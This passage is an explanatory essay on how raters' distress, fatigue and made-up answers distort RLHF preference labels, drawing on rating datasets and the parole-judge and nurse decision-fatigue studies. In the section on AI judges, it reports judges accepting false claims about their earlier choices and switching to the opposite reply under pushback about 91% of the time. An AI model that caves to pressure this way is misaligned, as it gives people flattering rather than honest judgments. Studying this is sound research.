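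Mood questionnaires and a rater's choices between replies involve no biometric data, so the AI Act's ban probably doesn't cover them, or a model that infers distress from labels. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) gives further protection to raters who work through online labour platforms. Article 7 bars these platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process any personal data on a worker's emotional or psychological state, or to infer that state from other data. The rule covers more than biometric data, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) points out that it applies even if the worker consents. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

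For platform raters in the EU, it looks unlawful to ask about mood and feed the answers straight into an automated system, or to infer a variable called "distress". Using hours and breaks as inputs looks safer, as long as nobody uses them to infer how the rater feels. It is less clear how a court would treat POPL, which might learn a reward function that fits distressed raters without anyone identifying it as one.

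### What to enter when the chatbot is in use

Once the reward model has a slot for the state, the developer has to put something in it whenever the model scores a reply for training the chatbot. There are three options: the user's current state, a fixed reference state, or an average over states. (Which of them is right is partly an ethical question.) In the two-weight example, with the drift penalty β at 0.1, they lead to very different chatbots:

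| Value entered | Score gap | Effect of training on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| User's current state, if the user is distressed | −0.4 | Favours the warm reply by 55 to 1 |
| Fixed reference state: calm | 0.8 | Favours the accurate reply by about 3,000 to 1 |
| Average over the two states | 0.2 | Favours the accurate reply by about 7 to 1 |

The developer has to know the user's current state to use it. The chatbot needs this information too, or at least signs of it in the conversation. Otherwise it can't distinguish which users should get the warm reply, and training will push it towards whatever scores best on average. The state also has to be up to date. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests this with simulated users whose preferences change over a long series of conversations. A model has to infer the user's current preferences from the history and then pick the best of five replies. If it relies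 on an outdated preference, it ranks the replies by a reward that no longer matches what the user prefers.

This option also relies on an assumption. The model learned how distress changes the choices of raters, who are at work and reading about a stranger's problem. The developer assumes that distress changes what a bereaved user wants in the same way.

A fixed reference state avoids both difficulties. The developer enters "calm" for every reply and uses the raters' states only to correct the labels. This is the correction that follows from the bias view, and the developer can keep the distressed raters' labels, which still help the model learn everything that distress doesn't affect. Like giving strained labels less weight, this method needs some calm labels on every topic. Otherwise the model has to guess the calm score from other topics.

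A developer who averages over states can choose the mixture. An equal mixture gives nearly the same result as the ordinary reward model, a gap of 0.2 instead of 0.18. But if distressed raters supplied 80% of the labels, an ordinary model would learn a gap of −0.16 and favour the warm reply. A model with the state as an input could still weight the two states equally and favour the accurate reply, or use the proportions found among users, if those had been measured.

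## The view that there is often no settled preference to recover

On the fourth view, many labels don't reflect a stable preference or even a regular link between how the rater feels and what the rater wants, because raters make up an answer when the task requires one. Averaging, correcting and conditioning each assume that one or the other exists.

### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a position paper by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), traces this view to two older lines of research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political question months apart, their answers were often barely related. Many seemed to have no opinion on the issue. People without an opinion still answer, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and researchers call these answers non-attitudes.

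The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whichever considerations seem relevant at the time. One sign of this is preference reversal, in which people choose A over B but rate B higher on a scale.

People can also be inconsistent when they judge chatbots. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four models side by side, then rated and ranked them. The highest-rated model was also ranked first only 68.8% of the time, compared with about 25% expected by chance. Both answers concerned the same conversations and came from the same part of the task, so a change in hunger or mood is unlikely to explain the mismatch.

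A non-attitude carries no information about what the rater values, whereas a constructed preference carries some, because it reflects considerations the rater cares about. Different circumstances could have brought other considerations to mind. The grief labels would probably be constructed preferences, because consolation and advice are both good to offer a bereaved person, and a bad shift may have made consolation more prominent in the rater's mind.

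### Repeated ratings in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM, a dataset whose participants scored chatbot replies from 1 to 100 with a slider. They found 683 pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 pairs, but the replies were identical in only 65. In the other 71, the rater may have been reacting to a real difference in the text.

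The researchers then kept the 44 pairs in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all the same, and sorted them into four types:

| Type | What lies behind the answer | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | 25 | Leave out or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot | 14 | Improve the question, interpret with caution |
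| Measurement artifact | Confusion or careless reading | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not fully formed | 1 | Use for training |

Their main example of a non-attitude is a participant who typed "Hello" and scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. They think a constructed preference explains why someone gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, since the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. Another participant gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that only repeated the prompt, presumably because they hadn't read it properly the first time.

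These cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected all 44 for being inconsistent. They also sorted the cases by their own judgment of the content, generally calling a case a non-attitude when they could think of no reason to rate the reply higher or lower. They put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like in that category.

Some of the inconsistency may come from the slider. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* reports a spike of scores at exactly 50, where people had left the slider untouched. Of the nine exact repeats that Ghafouri and colleagues print as examples, four, including the greeting, have a score of 50. After the first turn of a conversation, participants also rated two replies from the same model together, so some of the 44 may be pairs of scores given on one screen. Because these are absolute scores, someone who uses the scale erratically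 might still choose consistently between two replies.

Nobody measured the participants' state, so mood or tiredness could explain some of the cases. But the whole PRISM task took 70 minutes on average, which left little time for hunger or mood to change, so declining attention seems a more likely explanation.

### Wording and harm ratings

The second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), shows how much wording can affect ratings. In it, 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. Two prompts asked, in different technical terms, for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one person rated them 100 and 0. Across three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

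They also report that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This figure comes from a simulation that drew five raters at a time and counted scores above 50 as harmful. The appendix lists 17 flips (which would be 11% of the 150 prompts) when only the more consistent half of the raters remain, and 11 flips when only the less consistent half remain. These add up to 28 flips, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure may combine the two cases.

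Nobody rated a PluriHarms prompt twice, so "inconsistent" has a different meaning here. For each theme, such as child harm, the researchers compared the variance of a person's ratings on that theme with the variance of a random selection of that person's ratings. Someone who judges prompts by their severity would count as inconsistent, because their scores within a theme will vary widely. Li and colleagues deliberately built prompts that run from benign to clearly harmful, so a careful rater has good reason to use a wide range of scores.

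Still, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13 points higher on average, so the measure captures something other than errors that cancel out. Age, politics, education and other traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. The raters' state that day might have explained more, but the data don't include it.

### Choices that people do not recognise

Raters often fail to notice when someone attributes the opposite choice to them, though they might be expected to notice if their preferences were settled. In a well-known experiment on this effect, called choice blindness, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters then secretly swapped the pictures. The participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

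In Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. After some of their choices, a new page showed the reply they had selected and asked why they had picked it. On four trials per person, the page showed the rejected reply instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none.

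One participant chose an explanation that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. The page then showed the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Wu sorted all 200 justifications by the reply they described:

| Justification | Share |
|---|---|
| Reported the swap | 9% |
| Described the reply the person had chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped reply | 21% |
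| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

In over a third of the trials, people gave reasons that fitted their original choice while looking at the other reply. They apparently remembered something of what they had liked. Nine participants who reported no swaps during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so some failures to report a swap were due to politeness or indifference.

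The experiment is better evidence about memory than about preference. The page showed one reply without its label, and participants had no reason to suspect a trick. Because the swap came after the choice, a participant could have chosen for a good reason and then forgotten it or stopped reading. In an ordinary pipeline, the preference label would already be in the dataset by then.

It may matter more that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Two people would agree at about this rate if each independently chose the better reply 67% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.7, so the low agreement doesn't mean that participants were guessing.

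### What made-up labels do to a reward model

In a second experiment, Wu trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on HH-RLHF after randomly reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels. Wu tested them on 8,552 pairs with intact labels, measuring accuracy (how often the model scored the chosen reply higher) and the average score gap between the chosen and rejected replies.

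Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average gap for the smaller model, and reversing 33% halved it for the larger one. Accuracy changed little, with the smaller model losing only 4.5 percentage points when 30% of the labels were reversed.

Accuracy hides the damage because it counts only which reply scores higher. Reversing a share s of the labels shrinks a reply's lead over 50% by the factor 1 − 2s, just like the random survey errors that Clayton and colleagues modelled. As long as s is below half, the lead never changes sides, so with enough data the model still ranks the two replies correctly but learns a smaller gap. The middle column of this table applies the factor to a pair with a true gap of 0.8, and the last gives the loss of accuracy in Wu's smaller model:

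| Labels reversed | Fitted gap (theory) | Fall in accuracy (measured) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | – |
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 0.46 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 0.31 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

Corrupted labels did more than shrink the gaps between scores, a problem a developer could largely offset by lowering the drift penalty β. Wu tested this by generating 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, taking the reply each reward model scored highest, and scoring those replies with a model trained on intact labels. This selection depends only on the order of the scores, so shrinkage alone would not affect it. The selected replies got worse as corruption increased, and with half the labels reversed they were no better than random picks. The model trained on those half-reversed labels still ordered replies partly by length, although the labels contained no information. Each model's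 own top scores kept rising as the number of replies grew, as the maximum of a larger set tends to, so a developer who watched only those scores would see what looked like steady improvement.

These percentages refer to reversed labels. If raters make up their answers at random, half their labels will still match the ones a real preference would have produced. Reversing 16% to 33% of the labels therefore harms the data about as much as having raters make up 33% to 65% of them. The experiment also adds these reversals to the errors already in HH-RLHF, which Wu puts at 10–15%.

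Made-up labels are probably concentrated among close pairs, and Wu also tested the effect of wrong labels on such pairs. Reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed what the models learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. But Wu reversed every label in each group, and random answers would reverse only about half, so they should do much less damage.

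### Replacing tired raters with AI judges

AI judges don't get hungry or upset, and they can give more consistent ratings than people. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), an AI that scored sections of research papers gave more reproducible scores than the human annotators did. The paper warns that this doesn't make the scores more accurate, because a model can repeat the same bias every time.

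Wu's remaining experiment tested how firmly fifteen AI judges held their preferences. Each judge compared two replies and explained its choice. Wu then told it, calmly, that it had chosen the other reply. Nine judges almost always corrected the false claim, accepting it at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time.

Some judges were only checking the text of their earlier answer. When Wu had them first answer with just a letter, without reasons, acceptance of false attributions rose significantly in four of the fifteen judges. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six judges detected nearly every false attribution whether or not they had given reasons.

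Disagreeing with the judge had a much larger effect. When Wu correctly stated the judge's choice but said the other reply was much better and asked it to reconsider, the typical judge switched 91.4% of the time. This result covers thirteen of the fifteen judges, because a coding error spoiled the test for the other two. Ordinary labelling doesn't involve arguing with the judge, so this matters mainly if the instructions hint at the answer the developer wants. None of the fifteen is among the newest models, which may switch less often.

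The order of the options can also affect judges' choices. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their participants, using that person's profile. When GPT-4o held its own conversations with the four models, it ranked the model listed first as the best in 44.9% of trials and the one listed last in 7.2%. The human participants favoured each position between 23% and 29% of the time. When GPT-4o was given the transcripts of a person's real conversations, it identified that person's favourite model 40.1% of the time, compared with the participants' own consistency of 68.8%.

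On the fourth view, AI judges have a more basic problem. If people have no preference between two replies, there is no human preference for the judge to match, and its consistency can make things worse. When human raters split evenly on the grief pair, the reward model learns a gap of zero, and training doesn't push the chatbot toward either reply. If an AI judge picks the consoling reply 90% of the time, the reward model learns a gap of 2.2, and with β at 0.1 the chatbot would console nearly every time, even though people have no preference between the replies.

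### Replies to the sceptics

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that inconsistent choices can reflect a weak preference, as when someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, and that training on such choices can be defensible. Even the "slightly better" choices that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* left out of its tests may contain information. People repeated these choices about as often as they would if they favoured one reply 71% of the time, though the sample was tiny. Wu's experiment with close pairs suggests that labels like these strongly influence a reward model, so discarding them could make the model worse.

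Defenders of the standard approach also argue that a better noise model could handle the rest, for instance one that gives each rater an error rate and each item a difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the four types of answer need different treatments, and that a single noise model would not distinguish answers that carry no information from answers that depend on the wording.

This reply is stronger for some answers than for others. If raters without a preference answer at random, the Bradley-Terry model already handles their answers correctly by learning a gap near zero. But if they all fall back on the same cue, such as length or position, the model will learn that cue. A noise model can remove this shared bias only if the developer knows which cue to include. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters by consistency would improve the reward model.

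Inattention is a simpler explanation that fits much of the evidence, including the untouched sliders, the praise for replies that repeated the prompt, and the one-third of Wu's justifications that were too vague to classify. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and varies with content and wording. But people can pass an attention check and still skim a greeting. If inattention is the main cause, rater state becomes relevant again, because tired people are more likely to skim.

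People do seem to have stable general preferences. Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own descriptions of good AI behaviour from two years earlier, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. But this is an easy test to pass, since Converse's respondents would also have endorsed principles they had never thought much about. Someone can spend years sincerely wanting a chatbot to be both kind and useful without having a settled view on which of two replies to a grieving stranger is better.

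### What this means for conditioning on state

A rater's state can still affect labels when the rater has no settled preference, and it probably affects them more. Suppose distress adds 0.4 to the score gap in favour of a consoling reply. The chance of choosing that reply rises from 50% to 60% if the two replies were evenly balanced, but only from 95% to 97% if the consoling reply already led by 3.

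A reward model that takes state as an input could therefore predict labels better even if nobody's wants had changed, because it would have learned what distressed raters tend to come up with when they have to answer. The order of the replies, the wording of the instructions and the previous prompt may also affect constructed preferences, and few people would say that a rater wants something different when the replies swap places. Anyone who conditions on distress because they think it changes what the rater wants has to explain why it differs from these other influences. This is easy to explain for hunger and bread, because the body needs food, but much harder for a tired contractor reading about a stranger's grief.

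The same doubt applies to correcting the labels. Setting the state to "calm" produces the answer that calm raters construct. That answer may be more careful, but the correction doesn't uncover a preference that the distressed rater had all along.

A developer who takes this view seriously would first find out which comparisons raters have real views on. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest letting raters answer "unsure" and repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, 5% repetition adds $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. If raters were often unsure about the grief pair, the developer could treat the two replies as tied, or decide openly how the chatbot should respond to bereaved people instead of relying on preferences the raters formed that day.

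## Whether hungry or tired professionals judge differently: judges and nurses

The choice between these four views matters less if passing states hardly change what people decide. The most famous evidence that such states strongly affect decisions comes from Israeli judges, who granted parole much less often as time passed since their last meal break. Psychologists call this the hungry judge effect and have argued about it since 2011.

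### Parole rulings before and after meals

Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges had 22.5 years of experience on average, and their two parole boards handled about 40% of Israel's parole requests. Over three quarters of the cases were requests for parole. In the rest, prisoners or parolees asked to change their terms, for example by having a tracking device removed.

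A judge ruled on 14 to 35 cases a day, spending about six minutes on each. Breaks for a morning sandwich and fruit and for lunch divided the day into three sessions. For every case, the researchers recorded its position in the session and whether the judge granted the request. They counted postponements, which made up nearly half of all refusals, as refusals because a postponement left the prisoner's situation unchanged.

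The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end. After each break, the rate returned to about 65%. The study's best-known graph leaves out the last 5% of cases in each session because few sessions ran that long. In their supplement, Danziger and colleagues report a drop of about 45 percentage points when they include only 80% of the cases in each session. The fall to nearly zero therefore depends on a small number of cases in unusually long sessions.

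The pattern is evidence about the judges only if early and late cases were alike. Danziger and colleagues had good reasons to think they were. The judge decided when to eat without knowing the details of the next case. The judge usually heard cases in the order the prisoners' lawyers arrived, and the lawyers could not follow the proceedings from their waiting room. Early and late prisoners also had similar records. The decline in favourable rulings remained after the researchers controlled for the seriousness of the crime, time served, previous imprisonment and other factors. All eight judges ruled more favourably at the start of their sessions than at the end.

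The researchers proposed that making one decision after another tires judges, who then choose the easier ruling, which is to leave things as they are. Granting a request seemed to take more effort. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average, against 5.2 for unfavourable ones, and the written verdicts were almost twice as long. When the researchers included both the number of cases and the minutes elapsed in the same analysis, only the number of cases predicted the rulings. This suggests that repeated decisions matter more than time without food, but the two measures rise together so closely that the comparison is weak.

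The nickname "hungry judge effect" implies more than the researchers claimed. Every break combined food with rest, so they could not tell which of the two restored the judges. They also did not measure the judges' mood or mental fatigue.

### Prisoners without lawyers

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected in a letter to the same journal later in 2011. As Glöckner (2016) recounts in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, they interviewed people who took part in the hearings, including a judge, and concluded that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session, and boards were less likely to release them. The boards also tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break. With cases in this order, even a judge who never got tired would refuse more requests towards the end of a session.

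Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline persisted when they controlled for whether the prisoner had a lawyer. Glöckner points out that they did not say whether the decline was still as large.

Newer rulings from the same setting suggest that lawyers could explain only part of the drop. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) found that prisoners with a lawyer were 18 percentage points more likely to get parole than otherwise similar prisoners without one. Even if every prisoner at the start of a session had a lawyer and nobody at the end did, that difference would lower the parole rate by only 18 points, far less than 65.

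### An implausibly large effect

In a 2017 blog post, the psychologist Daniël Lakens argued that the drop in favourable rulings from 65% to 5% is too large to have a psychological cause. The drop divides the odds of a favourable ruling by 35, which Lakens, using Glöckner's conversion, treats as a difference of about two standard deviations. He notes that this is roughly the difference in height between young Dutch men and women. If a few hours without food affected people's minds that much, he writes, everyone would already know, and schools and hospitals would avoid working before lunch.

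Lakens found effects of this size in a large review of social psychology, but they were close to tautologies, such as the finding that psychological ratings are reliable. Measured effects of mental depletion are far smaller. Glöckner cites a replication by 23 laboratories that estimated the effect at 0.04 standard deviations, which was indistinguishable from zero.

This makes it very unlikely that hunger or fatigue caused the whole drop, but they could still have caused part of it. The conversion also measures the change relative to the spread between cases. If most parole requests are borderline and similar, a modest increase in a judge's strictness could reverse many rulings and appear as a huge effect, but this seems unlikely to account for a factor of 35.

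### How time pressure can produce the drop

Glöckner showed that much of the pattern could appear even if the judge's standards never changed. A hypothetical judge decides every case on its merits and allows an hour for each session. Before calling the next case, the judge roughly estimates how long it will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file. If it seems too long for the remaining time, the judge takes the break early and hears the case afterwards. Cases that end in favourable rulings take longer, so the judge puts them off more often.

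Glöckner simulated 10,000 cases in random order, 36% of them favourable, which was the overall rate in the Israeli data. In one version, the durations varied around the real averages of 7.4 and 5.2 minutes with a standard deviation of two minutes. When five minutes remain, only 12% of favourable cases are short enough to fit, compared with 46% of unfavourable ones. Out of 100 waiting cases, 36 would be favourable and about 4 of those would fit, while 64 would be unfavourable and about 29 would fit. Only 13% of the cases that the judge hears at that point therefore end favourably. The same calculation for other remaining times gives:

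| Minutes left | Favourable cases that fit | Unfavourable cases that fit | Favourable share of cases heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Nearly all | Nearly all | 36% |
| 10 | 91% | 99% | 34% |
| 7 | 43% | 81% | 23% |
| 5 | 12% | 46% | 13% |
| 3 | 1% | 13% | 6% |

The judge hears cases that don't fit in the time left in one session at the start of the next. Of the cases put off with five minutes left, 48% are favourable, so the favourable share at the start of the next session is well above the overall rate of 36%. In the simulation, this share started at about 45% and fell to nearly zero, although the judge was equally fair throughout.

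This version assumes the judge can guess how long a case will take. Glöckner also simulated a judge who cannot guess and stops after the first case that runs over the limit. The drop disappeared, because whether a session reaches its twelfth case depends only on the length of the first eleven. A drop of about 15 points came back when Glöckner left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as in the famous graph, and made each ruling slightly more likely to match the one before. A case that runs over the limit is likely to be long and therefore favourable, so cutting off the end of a session removes too many favourable rulings.

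The simulation shows that time management can create a steep decline, but not that the Israeli judges managed their time this way. Danziger and colleagues had reported that the judges knew nothing about upcoming cases. Glöckner also lists features of the data that the simulation does not reproduce well. The rate of favorable rulings started at 65% in the real sessions, compared with 45% in the simulation. It was high even first thing in the morning, when a judge would rarely have a postponed case waiting, and it fell with the minutes elapsed as well as with the number of cases. Glöckner estimates that time management could account for a drop of 15 to 45 percentage points, depending on how much the judges could foresee. Nobody could check this in the original data at the time, because the people who supplied it did not let the researchers share it.

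### New rulings from the same parole boards

Meier and colleagues, two of whom worked on the 2011 study, have since collected more data from the same setting and analysed 804 rulings on new parole requests from 2005, 2006 and 2008. The approval rate again fell over the course of a session, but only from about 60% to around 30%. The drop may be smaller because they kept the cases at the end of each session in the analysis. After controlling for the prisoner's record and other factors, they found that each later position in the session lowered the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points.

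Weinshall-Margel and Shapard were right that prisoners who appeared later were less likely to have a lawyer. The other 11 characteristics that Meier and colleagues checked did not change significantly with position. The decline appeared among prisoners with and without lawyers, so representation alone can't easily explain it.

Meier and colleagues also tested Glöckner's explanation that judges put off long cases until after a break. If so, cases at the start of a session should take longer than those at the end, but case length hardly varied with position. The decline was about as steep when they dropped the last five minutes of every session, where time pressure should matter most. It was smaller but still substantial when they dropped the first three or the last three cases.

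This is the best evidence that the order of cases influenced these judges, and it reduces the estimated effect to a more believable size. However, it is not an independent replication, and the two papers describe the order differently. According to the 2011 paper, the order depended on when lawyers arrived. In the newer paper, officials said that the prison service set it at random, though late vans and lawyers sometimes changed it. The researchers also excluded 779 postponed decisions from their main analysis, whereas the 2011 study counted postponements as refusals. Counting them as refusals gave similar results.

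Hunger is still only one possible cause, along with fatigue and mood. Meier and colleagues did not need to separate them, because they were using the order of cases to test whether early release reduces reoffending. They also cite research in which asylum judges with up to five cases a day were less likely to grant asylum to the earlier applicants. So the direction of the effect in the Israeli data does not hold for all judges.

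### Judges who fast

In *Ramadan Fasting Increases Judicial Leniency in Judges from Pakistan and India*, Mehmood, Seror and Chen (2023) studied roughly half a million criminal cases. They found that Muslim judges were about 10% more likely to acquit for each extra hour of daily fasting above the minimum, an increase of 4 percentage points in Pakistan and 7 in India. This is the opposite of what we would expect if hunger made judges harsher.

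Muslims who keep the Ramadan fast do not eat or drink between dawn and sunset. The Islamic calendar follows the moon, so over the decades Ramadan moves through all the seasons, and the fast lengthens and shortens with the days. Its length also varies with latitude, by up to two hours on the same day between the north and south of India. The researchers could therefore compare long fasts with short ones, not just Ramadan with other months. Courts assign cases to judges at random, apart from balancing their workloads, so non-Muslim judges served as a comparison group. Their acquittal rates did not rise with the length of the fast, and Muslim judges' rates did not rise with longer days outside Ramadan.

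The extra acquittals do not look careless. Higher courts reversed them slightly less often, and defendants whom judges acquitted during longer fasts were no more likely to face a new criminal case.

Victor Wu (2026), in *A Computational and Robustness Reproduction of "Ramadan Fasting Increases Leniency in Judges"*, reran the original code and obtained the same results for both countries. In the Pakistani data, the effect remained when Wu changed the control variables or adjusted only for differences between districts. It was also significant when Wu allowed each judge's rulings to be correlated. But when Wu allowed all rulings from the same month to be correlated, the standard error grew and the effect was no longer significant.

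Rulings from one Ramadan are not independent, because they share the same season, the same news and fasts of similar length. Labels from raters who all have the same bad week have the same problem. Half a century of data covers only about 50 Ramadans. The estimate did not change, and Wu judges the finding robust overall, but the month seems a natural unit because much of the variation in fasting comes from the calendar. The evidence that longer fasts cause leniency is therefore weaker than it would be if the half a million cases were independent.

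Even if the effect is real, it should not be attributed simply to hunger, because Ramadan also calls for prayer, reflection and self-restraint. In a news report, *Judges fasting for Ramadan are more lenient* (2023), one of the researchers connected the result to the idea of clemency in Ramadan, which he compared to the spirit of Christmas. Mehmood added that the judges he spoke to in Pakistan all agreed that "we are too lenient" during the month. Comparing Muslim with non-Muslim judges does not separate the effect of hunger from that of clemency, because both apply only to the Muslim judges.

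The judges' physical state is also hard to identify. Fasting judges are thirsty as well as hungry, and many sleep badly. They chose to fast and know when they will eat, unlike someone who has missed lunch because a meeting ran over. Mehmood and colleagues knew only the date of each ruling in India and only its month in Pakistan, so they could not compare a judge in the morning with the same judge in the afternoon. The length of the fast is a poor substitute for the time of the ruling, because roughly half of an extra hour of daylight comes in the evening, and by noon a judge has gone only about half an hour longer without food. In India, the leniency also seemed to persist for several months after Ramadan, when the judges were eating normally again, although that estimate was not statistically significant. Mehmood and colleagues do not settle on a mechanism.

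### Nurses at the start and end of a shift

Medical researchers have linked tiredness to many decisions, such as doctors prescribing more antibiotics and opioids later in the day and recommending surgery less often just before lunch. Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions wears people out and so changes their later decisions. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, think this literature gives researchers too much freedom to interpret their results. The theory rarely specifies in advance how decisions should change, so researchers can easily explain almost any trend over a day as fatigue. For example, a tired judge who falls back on the easy option would refuse parole, but in a criminal trial it is less obvious whether the easy option is to convict or to acquit.

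Andersson and colleagues wrote down their predictions and methods before they had access to the data, and a journal accepted the plan. They studied nurses on a Swedish medical advice line who rate how urgently each caller needs to see someone, from 0 (wait) to 4 (immediately). They predicted that tired nurses would more often choose their own usual rating for the caller's type of complaint, because this takes less thought. They also predicted that tired nurses would give higher ratings on average, because sending a patient to a doctor is safer than asking more questions.

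Calls go to whichever nurse is available, so nurses cannot pick the easy ones. Shifts also overlap between about 1 p.m. and 5 p.m., when some nurses are near the end of a morning shift and others have just started. In this study, the first group had worked 6.5 hours on average and handled about 26 calls, while the second had worked just over half an hour and handled about four. Because both groups took calls from the same pool of callers at the same time of day, the comparison is close to an experiment that assigns tiredness at random.

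The second comparison covered calls just before and just after a break of 8 to 40 minutes. It included only busy stretches, with at least five calls on either side of the break and no more than five minutes between calls. Nurses are presumably more tired before the break than after it.

The full dataset contained 231,076 calls and 174 nurses, but few calls met these conditions. The shift comparison used 9,648 calls for urgency and 6,158 for usual ratings, and the break comparison used 3,794 and 2,779. The researchers summarised each result with a Bayes factor, which measures how much more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Here it compares no effect with an effect in the predicted direction:

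| Comparison | Outcome | Estimated effect of tiredness (95% interval) | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of shift against start | Usual rating | Odds multiplied by 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 67 |
| End of shift against start | Urgency | +0.05 standard deviations (0.00 to 0.10) | 22 |
| Before break against after | Usual rating | Odds multiplied by 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | 26 |
| Before break against after | Urgency | −0.04 standard deviations (−0.10 to 0.02) | 48 |

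All four results favour no effect, and both estimates for breaks go in the wrong direction for the fatigue theory.

The Bayes factor of 22 overstates the evidence for no effect. Bayes factors depend on which effects the analyst considers plausible beforehand, and Andersson and colleagues specified a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, although the ratings run only from 0 to 4. This puts most of the weight on impossibly large effects, so even a small positive estimate counts as evidence for zero. Nurses at the end of their shifts gave ratings 0.07 points higher, almost two standard errors above zero. With a prior standard deviation of 0.28, the effect size the study was designed to detect, the same estimate would favour neither hypothesis by much.

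The intervals are more informative. At their upper limit, tiredness would raise the average rating by about 0.14 points, which is equivalent to nurses rating one call in seven a step higher. Tiredness may therefore have a small effect, but not one nearly as large as the drop in the parole rulings.

The share of calls given the highest urgency rating rose from 14.8% at about 8 a.m. to 19.3% at about 6 p.m. and 21.1% at midnight. Andersson and colleagues attribute this mainly to changes in who calls and which clinics are open, not to tired nurses. An analysis that ignored these changes would have shown an apparent fatigue effect.

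The study is limited because the researchers didn't ask the nurses how tired they were and inferred breaks from gaps between calls, some of which may have been spent on paperwork. The nurses also had software that guides them through a patient's symptoms, which may keep their ratings steady when their attention slips.

### What carries over to people who rate AI outputs

The studies measure different things, but we can convert each result into a Bradley-Terry score gap by taking the logarithm of its odds ratio. The last column of this table applies each gap to two replies that a rested rater would choose equally often.

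| Result | Change in score gap | New choice rate for an even pair |
|---|---|---|
| Parole, 2011 graph (65% to 5%) | 3.6 | 97% |
| Parole, 2011, 80% of cases in each session (65% to 20%) | 2.0 | 88% |
| Parole, newer rulings (60% to 30%) | 1.25 | 78% |
| Nurses' usual ratings at the end of a shift, upper limit | 0.18 | 55% |

If a fifth of the labels on such a pair came from tired raters, and β was 0.1, an effect as large as the one in the newer parole rulings would multiply the odds of the favoured reply by about 9 after training. An effect at the upper limit for the nurses would multiply them by about 1.4. The nurse study controls much better for differences between cases, so the last row is probably the better starting guess for ordinary tiredness. It is still a guess, because neither judging parole nor sorting patients is much like comparing two paragraphs.

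A judge can default to refusing and a nurse to the usual rating, but a rater comparing two replies has no obvious default. Tired raters might pick whichever reply comes first, which would add only noise if the software shuffles the order. Or they might lean towards the longer or more soothing reply, which would be a bias.

The professionals were also making decisions about other people, as raters usually do. A judge's hunger does not make a prisoner more dangerous, so these studies give a developer no reason to treat a tired professional's decision as a new preference worth satisfying. Meier and colleagues found that a higher chance of parole reduced reoffending, which is some evidence that the refusals at the end of a session were often mistakes. A developer would have no comparable evidence about whether the bereaved user should have received consolation or advice.

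These studies also did not test whether repeated exposure to disturbing prompts changes what raters prefer. Judges and nurses hear many distressing stories, but the researchers counted cases and hours, not exposure to upsetting material, and they did not measure mood.

The parole dispute does offer practical warnings for anyone who looks for such effects in rating data. Suppose raters can skip a comparison when their shift is nearly over. They will skip more of the pairs that include a long, detailed reply, because those take longer to read. If raters usually prefer the detailed reply, they will choose fewer long replies at the end of the shift, and tired raters will seem to prefer short ones even if nobody's judgment has changed. Glöckner proposed the same mechanism for the parole rulings. Asking the raters would not settle the matter. When Danziger and colleagues surveyed 16 parole board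 members, 15 thought that the order of cases made no difference, and the other thought that prisoners' chances improved during a session.

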